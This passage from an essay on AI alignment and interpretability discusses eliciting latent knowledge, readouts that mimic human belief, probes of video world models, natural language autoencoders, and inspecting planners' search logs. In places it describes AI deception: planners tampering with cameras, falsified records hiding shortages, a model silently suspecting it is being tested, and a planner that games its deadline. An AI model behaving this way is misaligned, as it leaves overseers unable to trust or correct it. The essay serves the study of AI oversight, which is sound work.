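If the machine plans with her world model, its predictions will be as poor as hers, but her concepts may not be defined in its own model. Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve this. If the pharmacists rank weekly reports, the planner learns to prefer weeks with no reported harm, whether or not any occurred. Ranking its proposed actions fails too, because people can't foresee everything an action will do.

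Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates people, whose problems he thought were mostly unrelated. Language models fall under this exception to the extent that they still imitate people. For example, a model that writes what a careful pharmacist would write can behave well even if no one has located the concept of harm inside it.

The argument shows that the problem exists but not how often it would matter. Unlike ghosts, vials, wards and doses are things that any system probably has to represent to manage a stockroom well. Harm is a less certain case, because people disagree about what counts as harmful.

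### What is in the cupboard

A planner may also represent the right fact but have a readout that reports something else. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a planner that guards a diamond and is judged by what its cameras will show. A plan that tampers with the cameras can look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. But the world model must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the cameras will show afterwards. The problem is how to train a readout, which they call a reporter, to reveal what the world model represents.

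In the stockroom, the reporter takes in the latent state and answers whether the cupboard holds what the record lists. The pharmacists label a thousand evenings with the right answer, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. Two very different reporters would match them. A direct translator finds what the world model represents about the cupboard and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what the record will show, then answers with what a person looking at it would believe.

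| Evening | Vials in cupboard | Vials in record | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy false entry | 0 | 5,000 | No | No |
| Skilful false entry | 0 | 30 | No | Yes |

Evenings like the first two can go into the training data, since anyone can see that 5,000 vials wouldn't fit. The reporters give different answers only on the third, which nobody can label correctly because nobody knows that it happened. If a pharmacist is fooled and labels it wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistake.

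Someone could count the vials in person. Christiano and colleagues agree that extra checks like this help, but they don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than a capable planner finds ways around them. The slow effects of a substitute drug are also harder to check than the number of vials.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the task of matching a learned model's concepts to human ones ontology identification. It considers how to train a reporter, a system that answers questions about the planner's world model. The aim is a direct translator, which reports what the world model represents, rather than a human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer. One of the many methods it describes is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to map the planner's concepts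 to human ones. But if the planner's world model is large and unfamiliar enough, that mapping becomes larger than the model of a person. Penalising computation is more promising, because a direct translator can reuse work that the planner has already done. It can still fail if the training questions are too easy for that saving to matter.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, also offered prizes for new ideas. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the latent state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the latent state as a source of random numbers to pick among situations that fit what people can observe.

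The researchers reject a method if they can describe a single plausible case in which it fails. This is a sensible way to look for a guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely a human simulator is in practice. A simpler experiment gives some reason for optimism. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then trained simple readouts on the models' internal numbers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. But training hadn't rewarded these models for hiding anything, and they had learned from human text.

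### What a vocabulary adds

The same ambiguity arises with language models. They learn to predict what people write, and people write what they believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a model that, when asked whether it is now completely honest, works out what the questioner is likely to believe and answers yes. Christiano and colleagues thought language models might become harder to understand as they improved, making it less and less clear whether their words expressed their own beliefs or predicted what a person would say.

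Still, a language model's internal states are already connected to words. A pharmacist can ask it whether a patient was harmed, then ask again in twenty other ways and compare the answers. A planner's engineers would have to build a readout for each concept from labelled examples, and examples of harmed patients are slow and unpleasant to collect.

The vocabulary may have a drawback, though. A language model has an excellent model of what people believe, so its parts can be used with little added complexity to build a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe instead of what the model has learned. A planner trained only on pumps and temperature sensors has no model of people's beliefs, so a penalty on complexity would probably work better against a human simulator there. A hospital planner would lose this advantage once it learned to predict the staff.

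### Natural abstractions

The worst cases above assume that a machine's concepts could be very unlike ours. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done the most to develop, is that they mostly won't be. An abstraction is a summary that keeps only the information that matters elsewhere. Someone planning deliveries needs to know how many vials there are and when they expire, but not where each molecule of glass is. According to the hypothesis, the world largely determines which summaries are useful, so different learners end up with the same ones. Wentworth's example is that even an alien would notice that studying one tree gives information about others.

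From this, Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, drew the ambitious conclusion that learning to read and edit an AI's world model would be enough for alignment, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. He thinks the main difficulty is getting a machine to pursue abstract goals instead of easily measured ones. If engineers could find the right concepts in a world model, they could build a different agent on it and define that agent's goal in terms of those concepts. He doubts that "human values" would be one of them and thinks something like "do what I mean" is more likely.

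Ruthenis also thinks world models are easier to read than plans. Many parts of a system have to use the same world model, so it should store information in a consistent format, and researchers who worked out the format could read everything at once. He admits language models don't fit this description well. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when writing about the city.

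A system can have human concepts without having human goals. One commenter raised this as an objection to Ruthenis's proposal, saying that two agents with the same ontology and different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis replied that he wasn't claiming otherwise, since knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want more of them. His proposal relies on engineers to attach the goal. That suits planners better than language models, because a planner's cost function is already separate from its world model. It also means that the planner's search will optimize for any mistake in the attached goal.

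A stronger objection is that a world model may contain several concepts that roughly match the human one. "Harm" could correspond to injury, distress, a longer hospital stay or an entry in the complaints file, and each is useful for predicting something. The model's training determines which of these it learns and how clearly. Ruthenis himself notes that people can be grouped by profession or by ethnicity, and that neither grouping can be recovered from the other. So even if convergence gave a planner every concept a pharmacist has, the engineer could still have to choose among four versions of "harm".

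### Evidence that different models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether models trained on pictures and models trained on text represent the world in similar ways. They used about a thousand Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model's latent space and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's. If the two models had nothing in common, these lists would overlap by about 1%. The best pairs reached about 16%, and better language models generally matched vision models more closely, even when the vision models were trained without text.

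The convergence is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining 84% is noise or a real difference. Captioned images are also a favourable test, because captions describe the things in a picture that people have words for.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, reports a stronger result. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text. They trained a network to convert one model's embeddings into another's without ever showing it both models' embeddings of the same text. The converted embeddings had to look, as a group, like real ones from the other model, and converting them back had to recover the originals. In the best cases, the converted embeddings had a similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

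Someone could try to translate a planner's latent states into a language model's in the same way, then read the result in English. But Jha and colleagues worked with embedding models that had all been trained on human text. The method also depends on the two sets of embeddings having a similar overall shape, and the latent states of a planner trained only on one hospital's corridors may not look much like those of a model trained on internet text.

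### Probes of video world models

A more direct test is to look for particular concepts in models trained without text. Researchers do this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a labelled property from a network's internal numbers. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed every layer of the encoder in V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model. They used pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a cube turning into a cone. In the early layers, the probes did little better than guessing. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, then fell towards the output.

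The encoder has therefore learned, without any words, something people would recognise as physics. But it spread a ball's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions, and the numbers that encoded direction hardly overlapped with those that separated possible videos from impossible ones. A hand-written physics program would store direction in one variable and also use that variable to check whether a video was possible. An engineer who found "direction" in this model would have found only one of the ways it handles motion.

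In an experiment very close to the cupboard example, Xie and Alanwar (2026, *Tracking Is Not Permanence*) made short videos in which a box closes over a ball, and checked whether V-JEPA 2 kept track of the ball. A probe on the encoder identified what was in the box with 91% to 100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds after the box closed. But the same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's predictions half a second after the box closed, and in none after that.

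This matters because a planner scores predicted states. An engineer could test h on encoded camera images, find that it works almost perfectly, and then connect it to a planner whose predictions leave out the heparin as soon as the cupboard door closes. No translation can recover a fact that the predictions don't contain in usable form. Xie and Alanwar found that a faint trace of a hidden object often survived, but it was too weak to settle whether the object was there.

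A little more training fixed the fault. After 3,000 further steps on artificial scenes with containers, the predictor kept the ball in 100% of scenes, up from 5%. The model's score on a standard test of intuitive physics also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did the score of a model whose extra training included no containers. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned a particular concept. The experiment used simple rendered scenes and did not include the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of a robot's actions.

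Making a concept easier to decode from a model doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) mentions a system, JEPA-x, in which training the model to represent the physical state made that state easier to decode without improving the forecasts.

The evidence on social concepts is thinner and less encouraging. According to *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), recent benchmarks show that vision models explain human social judgments less well than language models do. *SVBench* (2025) turned thirty classic psychology experiments into tests for eight video generators. The best showed some grasp of goals and helping but failed systematically when a scene depended on what somebody believed. *SVBench* evaluated only the generated videos, so the generators could represent beliefs internally without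 using them. Neither study looked for consent or deception in a planner's latent states, and running a stockroom honestly depends much more on concepts like those than on knowing which way a ball will roll.

### Turning internal states into English

For language models, researchers no longer have to choose a concept in advance and build a probe for it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations, the internal numbers at one point in a network, in ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training reduces the error:

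```
error = ‖h − Reconstruct(Verbalize(h))‖²
```

Nobody has to label what the activation h means, so a human simulator has no human labels to copy. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models. In one example, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, and the text produced from its activation indicated that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to describe a mouse, converted it back into an activation and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

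The tool also detected signs that Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

The descriptions contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce the rate. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method, because a false sentence can still be enough for the reconstructor to pick out the right activation. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the description is true. They accept that the editing experiments show that a state affects behaviour, but not that they show the state is a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues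 recommend trusting broad themes more than details and checking findings by other methods.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how useful the descriptions are. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to guess things such as an essay writer's native language. It guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, for almost all of the 32 ways they asked. So the tool brought out knowledge that the model had but couldn't report, which is the original aim of eliciting latent knowledge.

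After early training, the descriptions did not get better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. On some tests they got worse as training continued, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true statements throughout training made the text vague, so Bazzani and Mossing added that reward only at the end.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an alternative, the activation oracle, which is a single model that answers questions about the activations it is given. An oracle is more convenient for an auditor with one specific question, but researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know, which brings back the problem of the third evening.

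All these tests used language models. The verbalizer can write because it is a copy of a language model, and a copy of a planner couldn't. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that V-JEPA learns without text and can't draw its predictions either, because it has no component that turns latent states back into pictures. Builders could attach a separate language model, but they would first have to teach it to write about these states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with summaries of the text that the model had been reading. The obvious equivalent for a planner is video captions, but these describe what a person watching would believe, so training on them could bring back the human simulator.

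*Grounded World Model* (2026) instead gives the planner a shared vocabulary from the start. Its predictor works in the latent space of a model trained to match videos with text, so a user can state a goal in words and the planner can compare it with predicted futures. This is probably the best option for goals such as "the vials are on the top shelf". It helps less with a skilful false entry, which looks the same on video as an honest one.

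### Translations that go out of date

Even a perfect readout works only for the model it was made for. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, 30 for the vials in the cupboard and 2 for the patients waiting. A readout for waiting patients takes the second. If further training swaps the two positions in both the encoder and the predictor, the predictions are exactly as good as before, but the readout now reports 30 patients waiting. More generally, for any reversible change R of the latent space:

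```
new state      = R(old state)
new predictor  = R, applied to the old predictor's output
```

The new model makes the same forecasts as the old one, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the old encoding. Real updates usually shift the encoding gradually. Engineers can detect these shifts by testing the readout on old labelled cases after each update, and can retrain it if it fails.

Retraining on old cases won't help if the model has learned a distinction missing from the labels. The planner might discover that some patients do just as well on a substitute drug, and begin to represent two kinds of shortage where the pharmacists had one. The old labels count every missing vial as a shortage, so they don't show whether both kinds should cost 100 euros. The planner then faces the same problem as de Blanc's agent at the middle of the longer corridor.

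Freezing the encoder, as *Grounded World Model* does, keeps the translation valid but prevents the system from learning to recognize anything new. A language model can partly avoid this tradeoff. Even as its internal numbers change, it has to keep using "shortage" roughly as people do in order to predict their text, and it can ask the pharmacists in words what they want done about the substitutes. Reinforcement learning on results alone doesn't keep the model's use of words close to people's. A planner that keeps learning needs new labels from the staff after some updates, and someone has to identify those updates.

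## Inspecting a planner's predictions and choices

A planner's search can leave records that a language model doesn't have, although the planner doesn't write out its reasoning. Engineers can save every candidate plan, the states the world model predicted for it and its score from the cost function. They can also change one term of the cost function and run the search again. A planner of the kind LeCun proposes always picks the lowest-scoring plan it has found, whereas a language model can list options and their advantages but may not have chosen by comparing them.

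### One decision in the stockroom

Suppose the hospital also keeps 40 vials of the antibiotic in an emergency cupboard, and the planner can have them moved to the main shelf. The starting stock, daily use and charges are the same as in the first example. The log for the next three days might include these plans, with costs in euros:

| Plan | Leftover vials | Deliveries | Missing vials | Total | Total if deliveries were free |
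|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 30 tonight | 60 | 60 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Order 30 tomorrow evening | 30 | 60 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Take the 40 emergency vials tomorrow evening | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The planner chooses to empty the emergency cupboard to avoid the delivery charge. The last column shows that if deliveries were free, it would order 30 vials tomorrow evening instead. Doubling the charge for missing vials would not change its choice, because none of these plans leaves a patient without a vial.

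The predicted states are more useful here than the scores because they show the emergency cupboard empty on days 2 and 3. The cost function has no term for that cupboard, so the shortage doesn't affect the scores, but a pharmacist who looked at the predictions could object before anyone moved a vial. If an engineer then added a charge of 1 euro a day for each vial missing from the cupboard, the plan would cost 80 euros more and the planner would order tomorrow evening.

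A proper rerun repeats the whole search, because a plan that scored badly before may now score best. It should also reuse the same random numbers, or the result may change by chance. Engineers can try something similar with a language model by telling it that deliveries are free and asking for a new order. But this only tests how the model responds to a sentence, which may itself prompt it to order more often. Engineers can't set one of the model's motives to zero, because training doesn't store motives as separate terms.

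Plans are about as easy to inspect in this example as they can be, because the costs are written by hand, the predictions are counted in vials, and there are only three plans to read.

### Thousands of plans, each with one future

LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun and colleagues released in 2026, is close to the planner he has proposed. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes how LeWorldModel searches for a plan. It samples plans in rounds, with each later round sampled near the best plans so far. Like V-JEPA 2 with the robot arm, it scores a plan by how close the predicted result is to a picture of the goal.

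*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup for comparison, in which the search tries 300 five-step plans in each of 30 rounds. A single decision therefore takes 45,000 predictions. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 9,000 plans would need 25 hours. People could instead look at the winning plan and the best plan of a clearly different kind, and leave the rest to an automated monitor. The second-best plan would rarely help, because the later rounds consist mostly of small variations on the winner.

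LeWorldModel's predictor returns a single next state for each action, so each plan also comes with only one predicted future. A plan with a small risk of disaster could therefore look exactly like a safe one. For example, a stockroom planner built this way would show the wards using 20 vials a day, with no sign that they might need 35.

Even an overseer who reads every plan correctly can be wrong about what the system will do. Bansal and colleagues trained a network to write plans for LeWorldModel, and an early version learned to reach the goal at the end of each five-part plan. But it carried out only the first part before making a new plan with a new deadline, so it often kept approaching the goal without arriving. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, it succeeded in 52% of trials when it replanned after every part and 88% when it finished each plan. They called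 this "horizon-reset procrastination" and fixed it by rewarding the network for reaching the goal promptly. A stockroom planner with the same fault could fail to refill the emergency cupboard indefinitely, even though it showed a plan every evening to refill it in three days.

### Turning latent states into pictures

LeWorldModel's predictions are lists of 192 numbers. A JEPA like LeWorldModel can't turn these latent states into images, so researchers train a separate decoder to do it, as in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026). The decoder also makes mistakes, so Bansal and colleagues compared three images at each step: the real scene, the same scene encoded and decoded, and the decoded prediction. Differences between the first two come from the decoder, and any further difference in the prediction comes from the world model.

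They did this for a game in which a dot has to pass through a doorway into another room. The decoder was nearly perfect. Its images showed the predicted dot stuck against the wall while the real one went through the doorway, which exposed an error in the world model. The real dot still reached its goal because the system kept replanning. For the T-shaped block, the images were blurry. On new scenes, the decoder's error was only 3.7 times smaller than the error from always drawing the average image. People could see roughly where the block would end up, but not fine detail.

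Clear images of a planner's predictions don't guarantee that its plan will work. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a version of LeWorldModel with two levels of planning predicted states that decoded into plausible images, but its control often failed. The failures probably came from another part of the system, such as the choice of subgoals, and the images didn't reveal them.

JEPA can ignore unpredictable detail, which is also a problem for overseers because a decoder can't recover what the encoder dropped. If the latent state doesn't include the expiry date on a label, the decoder will either blur the date or invent one. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) aims to detect unsafe states in LeWorldModel's predictions. LeWorldModel's training includes nothing about safety or physical positions, so *JEPA-Shield* adds a decoder for unsafe regions and keeps extra information from the encoder about individual image patches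 for that decoder to use.

### Wrong effects and hidden helpers

To compare plans, a planner needs a world model that predicts the effects of actions, and a model can describe the present well without predicting those effects well. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three separately trained copies of LeWorldModel on a simulated running robot. A probe could read the robot's speed from the latent state. Vakalis made the same changes to the robot's actions in the simulator and in the world model, and compared the effects on speed five steps later. All three copies predicted these effects less accurately than a model that always predicts no effect.

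The latent state as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, but the part that encodes speed changed in a nearly unrelated direction, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too far. A general check of the predictions would probably have missed this. Another kind of model, trained five times, never failed as badly, but its predicted effects were hardly better than predicting no effect.

Even if the world model is faulty, rerunning the planner would correctly show why it preferred one plan to another, although that preference would rest on false predictions. This assumes that the predictions and the cost function determine the choice.

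Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that other components can do much of the work. They tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, a planner that also learns a policy (a network that proposes actions directly) and an estimate of future reward. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-jointed arm. They measured how well each model's rollouts matched what happened:

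```
consistency(H) = R² between  Pred applied H times
                      and    Enc(what the camera shows after H steps)
```

An R² of 100% means the predictions match exactly, and 0% means they are no better than guessing the average. On the cart task, TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% after ten steps when it received exact positions and speeds, but only 29.6% when it received images, though it still solved the task from them. In all three kinds of model, decoded predictions made from images had drifted from the real pole within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

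Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's learned policy and reward estimates and planned with the world model alone, to find out how the system had succeeded with such poor rollouts. Performance held up where the rollouts had been accurate but dropped sharply on the pendulum and the cart when the system used images. So the removed components had been making up for the world model's mistakes, and someone who decoded the rollouts would have learned little about why the system did well. They present these results as counterexamples from very simple tasks, and larger systems may behave differently.

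Developers have a commercial reason to rely on learned components, though. The final version of LePlanner's network makes 20 predictions per decision instead of 45,000, and it runs 3 to 49 times faster than the search, with similar or better success on most tests. But an overseer can inspect only four versions of one plan, and the reasons for preferring that plan are somewhere in the network. The critic in LeCun's design causes a similar, smaller problem. If it adds 70 euros to a plan because of the state the plan ends in, the log will contain the amount but no explanation.

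### Reading plans inside a network

If a learned network does part of the planning, overseers have to look for plans inside it. The clearest successes come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning, with no separate world model or search. For each square of an 8-by-8 board, probes of the network's activations predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets before the player had moved. The routes often had a flaw, such as a missing arrow, but they improved when the network was given extra time to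 compute.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network used these plans. They built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 where a box could. The network normally chooses the short route. When they edited its internal state to represent the long route, the player took that route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. The edits for boxes worked in 56% to 81% of levels. Edits based on random probes worked at most 34% of the time.

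Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a network of the same type can be read more simply, without a probe, because parts of its internal state directly hold the planned moves. They call these parts path channels. Editing the channels for the player's movements changed the next action as intended 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits based on earlier probes. Those probes had also picked up activity that merely accompanied the plan, which shows that a probe can predict behaviour well and still be a poor guide to what causes it.

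Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network's goal differs from the one it was trained on. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the values in the path channels don't depend on a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first as the plan forms. They used this to make the network take the longer route. The difference is harmless in Sokoban and would be hard to spot from ordinary play.

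Researchers have begun to run similar tests on world models. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) found directions that encode object positions in the internal states of two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Shifting the internal state along those directions changed the predictions to match. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an edit to start the intended rollout without disturbing anything unrelated. An overseer who wants to ask "what if the cupboard were full?" by editing a latent state needs a model that meets this standard.

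### A plan that the network ignores

Chess provided early evidence of planning in a network that wasn't built for research. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's usual search, on about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solved. A probe could predict the network's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on that future move's target square reduced the odds of the right first move, on average by enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found look-ahead of up to seven moves and evidence that the network evaluates several lines of play at once, though this varied greatly with the position.

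Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solved, so they couldn't see what happens when the network's move differs from its plan. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in the network's middle layers but not in its final output. In these puzzles the look-ahead was working normally, and a probe could still read the later move with up to 79% accuracy. A preference for safe play in the last layers had overridden the correct move. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal state against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

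Someone monitoring Leela's network could therefore read the plan correctly and still predict the wrong move. Leela's full search solves these puzzles if it runs long enough. This is a reason to keep an explicit search even when a learned policy is good enough to do without one, because the search can correct the policy and give people something to inspect.

Plans in Sokoban and chess are also much easier to interpret than plans for most work. The whole board is visible, the legal moves are known, and a plan is a path across squares, so researchers knew what to look for. Nobody has a similar list of what to look for in a plan to hide shortages from auditors for six months.

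### Learning what a plan is for

Even a fully readable plan may be hard to understand. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They compared the lines of play that its search chose with lines it rejected, looked for directions in the latent state that separated them, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They then tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, and removed the 97.6% that failed. After comparing the rest with human games, they removed 27.1% of those as not new.

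Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and tried new ones. These are the shares of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, the difficulty varied, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain may be luck or practice. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle about a concept before the lesson, but missed the right move in a new puzzle about the same concept afterwards.

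The grandmasters in the experiment had to work out the reasons for AlphaZero's moves themselves. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop that it was going to retreat a move later, and its line contained only the moves. The grandmaster worked out that the attack would provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, and Schut and colleagues showed that this weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. Pharmacists with a log of stock orders would also have to infer the reasons for them, but they wouldn't have centuries of theory to draw on, as chess players do.

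Schut and colleagues also strengthened some concepts inside AlphaZero that chess players already knew, and it got better at puzzles on those themes, so the directions influenced its play. The study with the grandmasters tested whether people could learn the new concepts, but not whether editing them would change AlphaZero's moves.

### Plan logs and written reasoning

A decoded plan shows the consequences a planner expects but not why it prefers them, while a chain of thought gives reasons that may not be the real ones. In the stockroom, a language model that emptied the emergency cupboard might write that it was saving the delivery charge, or only that the shelf needed restocking. If its reasoning didn't mention the cupboard, a monitor reading the text could miss the problem. The log of a planner's search always includes the winning plan, and rerunning the search would show the role of the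 delivery charge even if nobody had asked about it.

The log has other gaps. If the world model doesn't represent the emergency cupboard, no decoder will show that the cupboard is empty. If a learned policy made the decision, the rollouts may have had little influence on it. Rerunning the planner can explain a choice only as clearly as the terms in the cost function allow, so it explains little when most of the score comes from a critic.

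For routine decisions with hand-written cost functions and predictions measured in vials, the plan log is probably better evidence than a chain of thought. For open-ended work, written reasoning is much better evidence for now. METR's investigators used it to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack, while experiments on reading plans have used puzzles, board games and simple simulations.

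## Whether symbolic modules are easier to understand

The stockroom planner's log was easy to read because its predictions came in vials, while LeWorldModel's predictions needed a decoder. A neurosymbolic system could do without the decoder by keeping its rules, or its whole world model, in a form that people can read. A rule for reordering drugs might look like this:

```
if days_left(drug) < 7 and not on_order(drug):
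    order(drug, 14 * daily_use(drug))
```

A pharmacist who has never programmed can more or less follow this rule, and may notice that it ignores long weekends. An engineer can then change the 7 to a 10 without touching the rules for controlled drugs. They can also test the rule by itself. With 130 vials in stock and 20 used a day, the hospital has 6.5 days' supply, so the rule should order 280 vials. Testing or changing one belief in a neural network is much harder, because the numbers that encode it usually encode other things too.

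The researcher xuan, who worked on probabilistic programming as a doctoral student at MIT, is optimistic about this approach but admits that this is a minority view among alignment researchers. xuan hopes for methods that learn modular world models that people can "understand, verify, and edit" and that are still highly capable. Such models would reduce the need to elicit latent knowledge, because people could inspect the knowledge directly.

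The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI. In a 2022 online discussion, one participant summarized the view of Marcus and the computer scientist Judea Pearl as being that symbolic and hybrid systems are, in practice, easier to interpret and lose little performance, if any. The participant cited NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game in which programs without neural networks still outperformed those with them. The claim about performance has held up poorly, since language models now lead in most kinds of work.

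### World models written as programs

WorldCoder, which has a language model write its world model in Python, worked only in simple grid worlds. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, got further by splitting the model into hundreds of small programs called experts. In one game, for example, one expert makes the player die on touching a skull, and another sets the player's sideways speed to −2 when the player moves left on a platform. A language model writes the experts after seeing fewer than 1,000 frames of play. The system then gives each expert a weight, deletes those with very low weights, and repeats the process as it collects more play. To make a prediction, it multiplies the experts' probabilities together:

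```
P(next state)  ∝  P₁(next state)^w₁ × P₂(next state)^w₂ × …
```

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get past several hazards before scoring, a planner using the learned model collected the first key in both the original level and a rearranged one it had not encountered. A standard reinforcement learning method never scored in either version, even after 20 million steps. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the planner averaged −12, while the standard method reached 17 but only after far more training.

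The model of Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long, while WorldCoder's was under 100. The shorter program was easier to read but was a much worse model of the game. It let the player fly, and WorldCoder's programs sometimes included bullets, which the game doesn't have. An engineer reading the code could spot a function for firing bullets, which is an advantage over a latent state.

However, an engineer can't tell what the whole model predicts by reading the experts one by one. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that the wards will use 20 vials tomorrow and a 20% chance that they will use 35, while another gives 40% and 60%. If both weights are 1, the combined model gives 20 vials a 73% chance. If the second expert's weight is 4, that chance falls to 44% and 35 vials becomes the more likely outcome, although neither program has changed.

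*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad et al., 2025) describes a test in a harder setting, a survival game with randomly moving monsters. The system, OneLife, explores for a single life, with no goals or rewards specific to the game. It then writes laws, each with a condition and an effect, such as a law for how zombies move. Only the laws whose conditions hold affect a prediction, so a reader can ignore the rest. OneLife beat an adapted version of PoE-World on 16 of 23 scenarios.

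That result is relative, and OneLife's absolute performance was poor. Khan and colleagues mixed the game's true next state with altered versions that broke the rules, then checked which state each model gave the highest probability. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the adapted PoE-World and 8.5% for guessing. So people can read OneLife's model, but much of it is wrong or incomplete.

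It did better at comparing plans. In each of three tests, OneLife correctly predicted which of two plans would work better. One test involved fighting zombies, and the score was damage per second:

| Plan | Real game | OneLife's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a sword, then fight | 2.0 | 2.03 |
| Fight immediately | 1.0 | 1.67 |

The model ranks the plans in the right order but overrates the reckless one by two thirds, and a search over thousands of plans would tend to select plans with errors like that.

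Both systems were also given their symbols. PoE-World used software that lists the objects on the screen, and the researchers had to fix this software by hand for each game. OneLife's game gives its complete state as text, including each zombie's position. In slides presenting their work, Piriyakulkij and colleagues concede that symbolic world models "can only get us so far", because not everything in the world is a neat object. Neither experiment tested whether a system could learn from raw images what "skull" or "zombie" refers to.

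### Labels that the computer ignores

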